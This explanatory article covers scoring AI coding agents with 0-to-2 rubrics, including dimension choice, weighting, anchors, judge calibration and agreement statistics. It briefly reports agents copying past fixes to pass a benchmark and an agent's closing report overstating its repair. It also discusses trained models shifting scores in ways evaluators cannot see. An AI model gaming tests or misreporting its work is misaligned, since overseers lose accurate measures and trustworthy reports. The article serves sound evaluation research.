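# Scoring software agents with 0-to-2 rubrics: design, aggregation, weighting and rater agreement

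## What is a 0-to-2 rubric, and why are software agents graded with one?

A 0-to-2 rubric is a written scoring guide that a rater uses to give a piece of work 0, 1 or 2 points on each of several qualities, such as whether a program runs and whether another programmer could read it. Researchers and AI companies use such rubrics, and similar ones, to grade software agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming work by taking many actions on their own. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) still grade agents by running automated tests on their code, but tests cover only part of what people want from software and are sometimes wrong.

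An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools and returns their results. An agent asked to repair a login page will usually search the project's files, read the ones that look relevant, edit them, start the program, read the error messages and try again. At some point it stops and reports to the user. The artifact is whatever the agent delivers, such as a code change, a whole program or a document, and the trajectory is the record of its actions.

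Evaluators usually grade the result by running automated tests, asking an expert for one overall verdict, or scoring it against a rubric.

### Automated tests and what they miss

A test is a small program that runs part of the agent's code and compares the outcome with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used benchmarks for coding agents, takes its tasks from issues reported in public Python projects. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Tests are fast and cheap, and anyone can repeat them.

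METR's *Research Update* (2025) is an early comparison between test results and a careful reading of the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 38% of its attempts, the code passed the tests that human programmers had written for the same changes. METR then read 15 of the submissions and found none that the project could have merged into its main code without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but by METR's rough estimate they still needed an average of 26 minutes of human repair. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and two had other defects such as verbose or brittle code. METR scored each kind of failure 0 or 1 rather than on a three-level scale.

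That model is old now, but newer ones show a similar gap. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor guidelines of 12 projects into 823 checkable rules and ran four newer models on 500 tasks. The agents resolved more than 80% of the issues on average but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. One patch for Django, a web framework, passed the full test suite but ignored the project's written instruction on how to phrase true-or-false checks. Many of the rules are that minor, so the 43.1% figure measures conformity more than overall quality.

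Needs that the user never states are harder to test for. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a password manager that has every requested feature but displays the saved passwords in plain text. One of the 60 tasks in the paper's benchmark is a request to correct a typo in a configuration file for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers automatically. The correction is trivial, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, the component that spreads traffic over the servers, and a good engineer would say so beforehand. A test that the typo is gone would pass whether or not the agent gave this warning.

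Tests also suit some kinds of request better than others. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of SWE-bench with a sample of real requests to coding agents from June and July 2026. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the benchmark tasks, against 13.8% of the real coding requests labelled by type. Many different programs would satisfy a request for a new dashboard or a small web tool, so it is hard to write one set of tests that fits them all.

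### When the tests are wrong

A faulty test can fail good work or pass bad work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit of the 731 public tasks estimated that about 30% of them are broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

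The audit began with an automated filter. It went through each task's instructions and tests, together with models' attempts at the task, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed along two separate routes:

- **Agents and a researcher.** Investigator agents with access to the project's files and a working environment ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, several times over for each task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This route marked 200 tasks as broken, 27.4% of the benchmark.
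- **Human engineers.** Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They had to form a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis, and they escalated disagreements for further review. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

The estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither method covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true share would be higher if any of those tasks were flawed.

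OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. Some tests enforced implementation details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that hidden tests then enforced. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The two routes differed most on tests with too little coverage, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent route.

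Such flaws can raise scores as well as lower them. The leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks.

### From one verdict to several scores

An alternative to running tests is to ask someone who knows the project whether they would accept the work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes). They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR estimates that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

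An overall verdict reflects everything the expert notices, including things nobody thought to list, but it is also noisy. METR had the same maintainers review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR corrected for this by treating 68% as the maximum, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. A yes or no also gives developers little help. METR had to ask the maintainers separately for their reasons, which ranged from poor style to failure to solve the problem.

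A rubric splits a verdict into parts to be judged separately and describes in writing what earns each score. Some rubrics consist of dimensions, which are broad qualities, such as robustness or readability, that apply to many tasks. Others consist of criteria, which are narrow requirements that a rater can check one at a time and that usually belong to a single task, such as warning that deployment may replace the load balancer. On a 0-to-2 scale, each dimension has three anchors, which describe what a 0, a 1 and a 2 look like. For robustness, 0 might mean that ordinary bad input crashes the program, 1 that the program handles common errors but not rarer ones, and 2 that it handles both and tells the user what went wrong.

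Shi and colleagues' benchmark, Trace2Eval, uses a scale of this type. It has 129 tasks rebuilt from real requests, and each artifact gets a 0, 1 or 2 on eleven dimensions covering accuracy, code quality and user experience. A 0 means inadequate, and a 1 or 2 means at least partly usable. On one task, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro built the server side of a workflow-management program but left a placeholder instead of the user's screens. It scored 0 on both interaction and the presentation of information. After feedback on what was missing, the model added pages, forms and navigation, and both scores rose to 2.

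Heiner and colleagues instead use 1,287 criteria across their 60 tasks and grade each one as a pass, a partial or a fail. This is also a three-level scale, although their headline pass rate counts a partial as a fail.

Both groups leave the scoring to a judge model, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater, but they still run code. For 44 of the 60 sudo L7 tasks, the judge model receives the output of automated checks as evidence and assigns the score itself. Anthropic similarly recommends automated checks wherever possible, judge models where the task needs more flexibility, and human graders used sparingly to validate the rest.

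### Grading the artifact or the trajectory

A rubric can cover only what the agent delivered, as in Trace2Eval, or the trajectory as well. In sudo L7, the judge model also reads the trajectory and the agent's closing report, and the report can decide the result. In one task, which concerned unreliable fraud labels in a dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problem than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it opened its report by saying it had fixed the labelling when known faults remained. Sonnet's report described only the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added and what it could not repair without the actual data.

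Some faults don't show in the artifact. Dang and colleagues found that about half of the rule violations happened before the agent packaged its final change, for example in how it ran the tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied their solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Copied code may be perfectly good, so this kind of cheating shows only in the trajectory.

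Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody foresaw and checks for a particular sequence of steps are too rigid. This is a good reason not to grade agents against a guess about how a task should go. The advice applies much less when an agent breaks a rule that the project has published or makes a false report.

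### Reliability and validity

How far to trust scores from people or judge models depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent scoring of the same work gives the same result. Validity is how well the score measures what it is meant to measure, here the quality an expert would see. The SWE-Bench Pro audit showed that scoring can be reliable without being valid, because a test that enforces the wrong requirement can give the same wrong answer every time it runs.

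Raters can fail in the same way. Suppose two raters score a web page with a Save button by reading its source code. Both find the code that handles a click and give execution a 2, but neither presses the button, so they miss that it sends the data to an address that does not exist. Measures of agreement between them, including those such as kappa that correct for chance, would not reveal the error, because both raters gave the same wrong score.

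Shi and colleagues guard against this error by requiring evidence from the running program for four of their eleven dimensions. They also have the judge model score every artifact three times, and they caution that a grade can come out the same each time and still differ from the human one. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that has only been shown to be reliable. The method generates a rubric from the problem statement and the project's files, then scores code changes without running them. The scores repeat from one judgement to the next, but the paper lists as "not established" whether they measure how well a change meets its requirements, beyond their agreement with tests.

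### Two artifacts with the same total

Scores that are reliable and valid on each dimension can still add up to an odd total. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to add CSV export to a small web application, so that people can download their records as a plain table for a spreadsheet. Two attempts produce artifacts P and Q, and a rater scores each from 0 to 2 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | P | Q |
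|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 2 | 1 |
| Execution | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Readability | 2 | 2 |
| Documentation | 2 | 2 |
| **Total out of 10** | **8** | **8** |

P's code includes everything the user asked for, handles empty tables and odd characters sensibly, and is easy to follow. The instructions are also clear, but the application does not start. Q starts and exports a file, but it lacks one requested option and garbles some accented names.

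Most users would readily choose Q, since P also stops the rest of the application from working. A developer who could find the fault in P within a minute might prefer P. All ten scores are defensible, but the total of 8 doesn't help either of them choose. A rubric could give execution more weight than documentation. It could also use a gate, a requirement whose failure cancels or caps the credit earned on the others, so that good documentation can't make up for a program that does not start. The ten scores don't determine which of these is right, or how heavy a weight would have to be.

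## How are the dimensions chosen and the three levels described?

The scores in the CSV example depend on earlier choices about which qualities to score and what earns a 0, 1 or 2 on each. Trace2Eval is a useful example because Shi and colleagues explain where its eleven dimensions came from, how they refined the wording with human annotators and then with a judge model, and how they turned the grades into a total.

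### Choosing the dimensions

Shi and colleagues started with explanations that people had written for preferring one coding output to another, and counted how often each concern came up. Functional completeness appeared in 58.5% of the explanations, and whether the program would run appeared in 33.8%. Experts then reviewed the concerns, settled on eleven dimensions in three groups and drafted anchors for each. Some dimensions cover several concerns. Requirement implementation, for example, includes whether the agent obeyed the user's technical constraints.

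The table shows how often people raised the main concern behind each dimension, what evidence a score needs and how much the dimension counts towards the total.

| Group | Dimension | Explanations raising it | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Requirement implementation | 58.5% | Source code | 22.5% |
| Accuracy | Code execution | 33.8% | Running program | 20% |
| Accuracy | Data authenticity | 10.8% | Running program | 7.5% |
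| Code quality | Readability | 12.3% | Source code | 7.5% |
| Code quality | Robustness | 26.2% | Source code | 10% |
| Code quality | Use of time and memory | 6.2% | Source code | 5% |
| Code quality | Repair cost | 4.6% | Source code | 5% |
| Code quality | Architecture and technical choice | 16.9% | Source code | 7.5% |
| User experience | Interface and interaction | 13.8% | Running program | 7.5% |
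| User experience | Information presentation | 6.2% | Running program | 5% |
| User experience | Feature richness | 10.8% | Source code | 2.5% |

Data authenticity measures whether the figures a program displays come from real input or calculation. One finance application in the study had polished pages, but its summary figures were hard-coded and its expense form did nothing useful. Repair cost is how much work the remaining defects leave for the user, and feature richness covers useful additions that nobody asked for.

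The experts did not use the percentages as weights. Robustness came up more than twice as often as data authenticity, yet its weight is only a third higher. That is reasonable, because a count of mentions shows how often a concern influenced someone's preference but is little evidence of how much harm the defect does. The counts also look small. All the published percentages are consistent with whole-number counts out of 65, so a concern listed at 1.5% may come from a single explanation.

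A method that starts from preferences can also leave out qualities that matter to users but seldom decide a comparison. If two outputs both store passwords in plain text, nobody will give that as a reason for choosing between them, and an annotator who looks only at the screens may not notice it. None of the eleven dimensions is devoted to security. A team that copies the method would need to add those qualities separately.

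### Turning the grades into a total

Experts gave accuracy 50% of the total weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. They also gave each dimension priority points within its group. A dimension's weight is its share of the group's points multiplied by the group's percentage. Requirement implementation has 45 of the 100 points in the accuracy group, so its weight is 0.50 × 45/100 = 22.5%. Robustness has 20 of the 70 points in the code quality group, so its weight is 0.35 × 20/70 = 10%. Adding a dimension to user experience would reduce the weights of the other three in that group and leave accuracy at 50%.

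Scoring one artifact then takes five steps:

1. One agent reads the source code, another runs the program, and the judge model uses their evidence to grade each dimension 0, 1 or 2.
2. The whole process, including the collection of evidence, takes place three times. No run has access to what another run found.
3. The three grades for each dimension are averaged, so 2, 2 and 1 become 1.67.
4. Dividing by 2 puts the average on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it becomes 0.83.
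5. The total is the weighted average of these results, multiplied by 100.

As a formula:

**total = 100 × sum of (weight × average grade ÷ 2) ÷ sum of weights**

Both sums leave out any dimension that does not apply to the task or has no valid grade. This renormalisation keeps the remaining weights in the same proportion. A model's overall score is the plain average of its totals across tasks.

One of the paper's cases shows how much that step can matter. An agent running the model GLM-5.2 had to add a login endpoint (an address to which other programs send login details) to an existing server application. The first version did not compile. Its average grades were 2 for readability and for use of time and memory, 1.67 for architecture, 1.33 for repair cost, 1 for requirement implementation, data authenticity and robustness, 0.33 for feature richness, and 0 for execution, interface and information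 presentation.

With the published weights, the total is 42.5. (The paper gives 46.97 because it uses an unweighted average for this one illustration.) But the task as described was to produce a service for other programs, which has no obvious need for a screen. If the two dimensions about screens did not apply, the remaining weights would add up to 87.5%, and the total would be 42.5 ÷ 0.875 = 48.6, about six points higher before the agent changed anything. In its revision, the agent added a login form, and the grades on both dimensions rose from 0 to 2. It is safer to decide which dimensions apply to each task before anyone sees an artifact.

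### When a check could not be made

A 0 should mean that the rater looked at the work and found it inadequate. A crash in the rater's browser or an unreadable answer from the judge model provides no evidence about the work.

The login case came close to this problem. The agent's environment had neither Java nor Maven, the tool that builds the program, so any build there would have failed whether or not the code was sound. A 0 for execution was justified only after the later scoring run, which had both tools and revealed that part of the source was cut off and that some components did not fit together.

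Shi and colleagues tell the judge model to distinguish failures of the evaluation from defects in the artifact. They leave a dimension unscored if none of the three runs gives a valid grade. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, provides a "cannot assess" verdict and by default leaves criteria with that verdict out of the total. The software-building benchmark *SaaSBench* (2026) does the same when a call to the judge model fails.

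*DuMateBench* (2026), which evaluates agents on office-style work such as reports and spreadsheets, takes the opposite approach. A criterion marked "cannot assess" contributes nothing to the score, so incomplete evidence cannot raise it. The mark applies when the artifact does not contain enough evidence, which may well be the agent's fault. The two policies can be reconciled by asking who caused the gap. The score should stay blank if the evaluator's equipment failed, but a 0 is fair if the agent never delivered the file that the rater needed.

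Leaving a dimension unscored can still give a misleading result. Suppose the evaluator's browser breaks while they are scoring the two CSV artifacts, and nobody can test execution. Recording execution as 0 lowers Q from 80% to 60% because of a browser fault. Leaving it out gives Q 75%, but it also gives P, which doesn't start, a perfect 8 out of 8. For a dimension as important as execution, the only good solution is to repair the equipment and run the check again.

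### Writing the anchors

Suppose the anchor for a 1 on robustness reads "partly robust", and artifact Q exports ordinary records correctly but garbles some accented names. Two raters can both follow this anchor and give different scores. One gives Q a 1 because most of the names come out right, and the other gives it a 0 because the file corrupts people's names.

Rao and Callison-Burch take from educational testing the remedy of defining each level by behaviour that a rater can observe, rather than by adjectives of praise or blame. Their example of a good anchor is a response that cites at least three peer-reviewed sources, and their example of a bad one is a response that "demonstrates excellent research".

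For the CSV task, observable behaviour means choosing some difficult inputs in advance. Three likely ones are an empty table, values that contain commas, and names with accented letters. Commas matter because a CSV file uses them to separate its columns, so a careless program would split "Smith, Anna" across two. The anchors could then read:

| Score | Robustness of the CSV export |
|---|---|
| 0 | With at least one of the three inputs, the export crashes, loses records or puts values in the wrong columns. |
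| 1 | The export never does any of these things, but at least one input produces a smaller fault, such as garbled letters or missing column headings. |
| 2 | All three inputs produce a correct file. For an empty table, that means a file with column headings or a message that there is nothing to export. |

Q earns a 1. P earns a 2 because its code handles all three inputs, which a rater can confirm by reading the code even though the application does not start. The line between 0 and 1 is a matter of judgement. Lost records rank below garbled letters under these anchors because a user may never notice a missing row, but an office that prints name badges might draw the line elsewhere. Once the line is set, any disagreement about Q is a factual one that raters can settle by opening the file.

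Anchors as specific as these fit only one task. A dimension that applies to 129 tasks needs more general wording, and Trace2Eval adds instructions on where to look to its anchors. For robustness, the judge model must check how the code validates input and recovers from errors, and whether the program handles an error usefully or silently hides it. A team could also keep the anchors general and write a new list of difficult inputs for each task.

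The middle level is the easiest to neglect. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that research a question and write a long report. It gives its judge models a single description of "partially satisfied" for all 2,593 criteria: "Some elements are present but incomplete, lacking depth, or missing important aspects." The criteria are specific, but this description does not define how much may be missing before a partial becomes a fail.

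Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, offer five checks for rubrics used on chatbot answers, and most of them carry over:

- The criterion measures one behaviour.
- Its scoring conditions do not contradict each other.
- A rater can judge it from the available record.
- The conditions for high and low scores are concrete enough to apply.
- It is clear when the criterion applies.

On a three-level scale, the fourth check must also cover the middle score. Describing a 1 as "partly robust" would fail it, even if the anchors for 0 and 2 were excellent. Rao and Callison-Burch also instruct the judge model not to choose a middle option just because it is uncertain. Without this instruction, a 1 can mean either that the work is half good or that the judge couldn't tell.

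Evidence that observable anchors help comes from outside coding. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared model and human ratings of learners' essays, chatbot replies and other material. Judge models appeared to come closest to human ratings where a level description pointed to something visible in the text. Where a level depended on conventions that the raters knew, such as how well language learners usually write, every language model erred in the same direction. The models may have lacked that knowledge, but the data could not rule out other explanations, such as a general tendency to avoid top marks. For software, an anchor such as "adequate error handling for a small internal tool" has the same weakness, because the rater must know what such tools are normally like.

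Raters can misapply even a clearly worded criterion if its scale runs against the meaning of the words. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a medical criterion that a response passes only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. Given a response made up entirely of such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that it should fail but then recorded a pass. Trace2Eval's "repair cost" dimension could cause a similar error, since a score of 2 means a low repair cost. A name such as "ease of repair" would avoid this.

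### Counting each defect once

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent units. Software rarely divides so neatly. A rater could penalize P's failure to start five times, once in each score, by reasoning that the export isn't available to the user, nobody can see how P handles bad input, and the instructions describe a program that does not run.

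Shi and colleagues tell the judge model to respect the boundaries between dimensions and not to penalise the same defect repeatedly. The evidence rules help keep the dimensions separate. For requirement implementation, the rater must locate the code for each requested function or establish that it is missing. Execution covers whether the function works when someone uses it. A rubric for the CSV task could add an explicit rule that raters score each defect under the dimension it affects most directly and treat it as repaired when scoring the others. P's failure to start would then count only under execution, Q's missing option only under requirements, and Q's garbled names only under robustness.

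This rule makes the scores more informative because each one reflects a different problem. Any harsher penalty for a fatal fault such as P's must come from the weights or a gate.

Repair cost is harder to separate from the other dimensions. The judge model must identify the remaining defects and then estimate how much code a repair would affect, so it has to reconsider faults that other dimensions already cover. The dimension does add information, because P's fault might take a minute or a week to fix. But an artifact with many defects will usually lose points under repair cost as well, and the 5% weight limits this double counting without removing it.

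### Calibrating people first, then the judge model

Anchors that seem clear to their author may not be clear to others. Shi and colleagues tested theirs in two stages, the first using only human annotators. Two annotators, each with a computing degree and at least two years' experience in software development, independently scored the same artifacts and gave a reason for every score. The researchers compared the scores and reasons, revised the anchors that the annotators had read differently, and had them score again, repeating this process until they considered agreement high. They do not name a threshold, and the agreement they report is weak on several dimensions.

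A third annotator then examined each artifact along with both sets of scores and reasons, and set the reference score. This annotator could correct an oversight that the first two shared, such as a button that neither had pressed. But seeing their scores may have biased the reference score towards them, so the reference score is not a fully independent check.

In the second stage, the judge model received the rubric written for people. Its scores did not match the reference scores well enough, so the researchers revised its instructions over several rounds while keeping the dimensions, weights and reference scores fixed. If the reference scores could also change, agreement might improve simply because people had adopted the model's reading of the rubric.

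The final instructions for the judge model are more detailed than those for people. They state what evidence to inspect, how serious a defect must be to lower the grade, and which dimension covers a borderline case. An experienced developer can often work these things out from context. The extra detail also carries a risk, because rules written to remove disagreements on one set of artifacts may work less well on new ones. Shi and colleagues appear to have measured the finished judge model on the same 56 artifacts used in the calibration study. If so, their results probably overstate its performance.

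### Examples and longer wording

If judge models need more detail than people, one option is to have a language model expand every criterion automatically. Sharma and colleagues tested this on research reports, not code. They took criteria written by human experts, often with a few short examples in brackets, and compared them with two altered versions. In one, a language model only removed the examples. In the other, it expanded each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, with added facts, definitions and examples.

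Macro F1 measures agreement between human and model verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts each type of verdict equally. The figures match those for a single judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each range covers the reports of three research agents.

| Change to the criteria | Yes/no verdicts | Three-level verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Including short examples | +1.2 to +2.8 points | +2.5 to +3.6 points |
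| Automatic expansion | −19.3 to −21.6 points | −15.0 to −18.8 points |

The paper's text rounds these to gains of about 2 to 4 points and losses of about 15 to 20. The gain from examples is small but appears in all six comparisons. The loss from expansion is large enough to make the scores much less useful. Sharma and colleagues attribute this loss to shifts in meaning and emphasis.

The instructions for the expansion suggest a more specific cause. The model had to keep the original meaning but also "add any information that may be missing". For the CSV task, a criterion that accented names must survive the export might grow to cover emoji, Arabic script and several file encodings. An artifact that met the original criterion could then fail the expanded one. The human raters presumably used the original wording, so they and the judge model would have applied different standards.

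Han and Kim tried a more cautious rewrite of rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, telling the editing model to clarify each rubric without adding new requirements. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets, so the rewrite neither improved agreement nor detectably harmed it. This suggests that the harm in ResearchRubrics came more from the added requirements than from using a language model as editor, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

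More context and well-chosen examples can also help, depending on the judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave judge models extra context and examples of high, medium and low scores, and had them score each quality in a separate request. On one set of student essays, these changes together raised GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on all five qualities but lowered Llama 3.1's on three. Both models are old now, but the result is a reason to test a revised rubric with the judge model that will use it.

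Such a test needs human scores. In their main experiment, Han and Kim found the clauses on which five judge models disagreed most and had an editing model rewrite only those. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose clearly, from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The editing model could make a clause less ambiguous without any information about which meaning the experts intended. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement between judge models to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

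## Are three levels better than two, or than five or ten?

Adding levels to a score can provide more information about the work, but each new level creates another boundary on which raters can disagree. The evidence on the best number of levels is indirect, because nobody appears to have scored the same software on two, three, five and ten levels and compared the results.

### Scores as cutoffs on a hidden scale

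We can model each artifact as having a hidden amount of some quality, such as robustness, between 0 and 100. A rater forms an impression of that amount and compares it with one or more cutoffs. Pass/fail needs one cutoff, a 0-to-2 scale needs two, and a ten-level scale needs nine.

Suppose the artifacts are spread evenly over the hidden scale and the cutoffs divide it into equal bands. A second rater is slightly stricter and places every cutoff four points higher. The two raters give different scores whenever an artifact falls between the first rater's cutoff for a score and the second rater's cutoff for the same score. The table shows how often this happens, with scores converted to a percentage of the maximum so the scales can be compared.

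| Levels | Cutoffs | Width of each band | Artifacts scored differently | Size of each difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 points | 4% | 100 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 2 | 33 points | 8% | 50 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 points | 16% | 25 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 9 | 10 points | 36% | 11 points | 4 points |

A ten-level scale places an artifact five times as precisely as a two-level scale, but raters using it disagree nine times as often. Each disagreement is much smaller, so the average difference between their scores stays the same. A study that measures agreement only by counting identical scores will therefore tend to favour short scales, even if the raters' impressions of the work are equally close on every scale.

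The average difference stays the same only if raters can place the ninth cutoff as consistently as the first. For the CSV export, lost records and garbled letters give two cutoffs that anyone can check by opening the file, but it would be hard to think of seven more. Raters place cutoffs without such anchors by feel, so the average difference grows too.

### Does a middle level reduce agreement?

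The most striking result against three levels comes from ResearchRubrics, the benchmark of long research reports. Sharma and colleagues compared three judge models with nine human experts on 303 reports and measured agreement with macro-F1. For one type of verdict, such as "partially satisfied", precision is the share of the model's partials that the experts also marked as partial. Recall is the share of the experts' partials that the model found. F1 combines the two:

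**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 across verdict types, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell systems apart.

Much of the gap comes from the metric. If each type of verdict is equally common, a judge guessing at random has precision and recall of 1/2 on two levels and 1/3 on three, so its macro-F1 falls from about 0.50 to 0.33. That drop of 0.17 is close to the 0.19 drop in the judges' average score. The judges scored 0.23 above guessing on two levels and 0.21 above it on three.

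Some of the difference remains. With two levels, the judges' agreement was 46% of the way from guessing to perfect, compared with 32% with three. Both figures are rough because they treat all verdicts as equally common, which real verdicts are not. Still, they suggest that the three-level verdicts were somewhat harder to match, but that the difference in difficulty is smaller than the raw gap.

The researchers also derived the two-level verdicts from the three-level ones, by counting every "partial" as a "fail". This turns each disagreement between "partial" and "fail" into an agreement and creates no new disagreements, so the share of identical verdicts could only rise or stay the same. The experiment therefore can't show whether people and models would have agreed more if they had been asked a yes/no question from the start. All the criteria also shared the same vague description of "partially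 satisfied", which may have lowered three-level agreement.

The claim about telling systems apart rests on three research agents.

| Research agent | Score on three levels | Score on two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| OpenAI | 0.664 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | 0.566 | 0.487 |

The three agents rank in the same order on both scales, and the gaps between them are slightly wider on two levels. Partial credit therefore added nothing to this ranking, but three agents are too few to settle whether it helps with ranking in general. A developer may also want to know more than the ranking, and a two-level scale does not distinguish work that partly met a criterion from work that did not address it at all. Since a partial verdict earns half credit, the differences between the columns imply that partial verdicts accounted for roughly 12% to 16% of the available weight.

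*SLR-EVAL* (2026) offers a comparison from software engineering, although its agents review designs rather than write code. Each agent reads an early proposal for a change to a project such as Linux or Kubernetes, lists its flaws and suggests revisions. Three judge models then compare the list with criteria drawn from what the project's experts said about the proposal. The 1,726 criteria and 23 agents give 39,698 cases, each with nine verdicts, three from each judge model.

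Agreement was almost as high on three levels as on two. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.836 on two levels and 0.819 on three. Any two verdicts matched 94.1% of the time on two levels and 92.3% on three. All nine verdicts matched in 85.8% of cases on two levels and 81.5% on three.

But the third level in *SLR-EVAL* is for contradictions, not for partly met criteria. An agent scores 1 for satisfying a criterion, 0 for missing it and −1 for contradicting what the experts decided. The judge models could also label an answer as partial, but that label scored 0 and is not part of the comparison. Contradictions were rare, and the agent with the most had about two per task, out of an average of 30 criteria. So a rare and sharply defined third level reduced agreement only slightly, but this is almost no evidence about the effect of a middle level that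 raters would use often.

Two people also labelled 852 cases using only yes or no. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of them (κ = 0.75), and a single verdict from a judge model agreed with a person on 89.9% on average (κ = 0.74). Taking the majority of the nine verdicts raised agreement from 91.3% to 92.4% with one person and from 88.5% to 89.7% with the other.

The remaining disagreements were mostly in one direction. In 32 cases the two people agreed with each other but not with the judge models' majority verdict, and each time that verdict was to withhold credit. On the hidden scale, the models seem to have set a higher cutoff than the people did. Pass/fail has only one cutoff, but raters can still put it in different places.

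### What pass/fail hides

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for keeping at least three levels. It considers language models trained with a judge model's scores as the reward, where the trained model may learn to change its scores in ways the evaluator cannot see.

Suppose a pass requires 60 on the hidden scale, and training moves every score 50% farther from that cutoff. A score of 70 rises to 75, and a score of 35 falls to 22.5. The failing work has become much worse, but no pass/fail verdict has changed. Cole calls this kind of change a stretch. A second cutoff at 30 would make it visible, because the work that fell from 35 to 22.5 would drop from a 1 to a 0.

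The general proof assumes that the hidden scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The curve has two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation (a measure of spread), and each cutoff gives one equation.

Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve and 16% of its answers reach the pass mark of 60. About 16% of values on a bell curve lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the mean plus the standard deviation must equal 60. A mean of 30 with a standard deviation of 30 fits, but so does a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If half the answers reach a lower cutoff of 30, the mean must be 30 and the standard deviation 30. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about 98% would reach the lower cutoff.

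Under these assumptions, two fixed cutoffs are enough to rule out a stretch, and a fourth or fifth level adds nothing for that purpose. Finer scales can still reveal some changes within one of the three levels, but they require more cutoffs to stay fixed. In Cole's runs, the judge model's cutoffs drifted by more than sampling noise would explain.

Cole tested the idea on answers to mathematics and science problems from the MATH and SciBench benchmarks. One judge model graded each answer on seven criteria. Cole fitted the hidden-scale model to 8,192 answers from each benchmark and then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time, for a total of 14 experiments. All 14 stretches were visible on three levels but, as the theory requires, not on two. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected a stretch by a factor of 1.5 at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

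That detection rate is a best case, because the test used the exact distribution of scores before and after the change. The stretches were also artificial. Cole searched data from real training runs for a harmful change that would not show up in the verdicts at all, and did not find one. No one checked the judge model's grades against human grades.

Cole also assumes that in ordinary improvement, one underlying ability raises the scores on all criteria together, each by its own amount. This assumption fitted MATH and SciBench approximately but failed on HealthBench, where it predicted the changes in scores less accurately than a forecast of no change. Cole suggests this is probably because medical tasks vary too much for a single ability to explain improvement on every criterion. The proof about stretches does not need the assumption, but monitoring a real model does, because an evaluator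 has to know what normal improvement looks like before calling a change suspicious. Requests to coding agents are also varied, so the assumption may fail there too.

If a model learns a polished, confident style that raises its score on every criterion by as much as greater ability would, its scores will match those of a better model, however many levels the rubric has. Detecting this deception takes outside evidence, such as correct answers not used in training.

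If an agent's failed attempts go from nearly working to hopeless, its pass rate stays the same, but a middle level would reveal the decline. This benefit depends on raters using the middle level. Cole's judge model gave the middle grade about 17% of the time, but only 7% of the time on one criterion. When a judge model rarely gives middle scores, a three-level scale becomes close to pass/fail.

A team that records 0-to-2 scores can also convert them to pass/fail later, as Heiner and colleagues do for their headline pass rate, but a team that records only pass/fail can't recover the middle scores.

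### Five levels, ten levels and more

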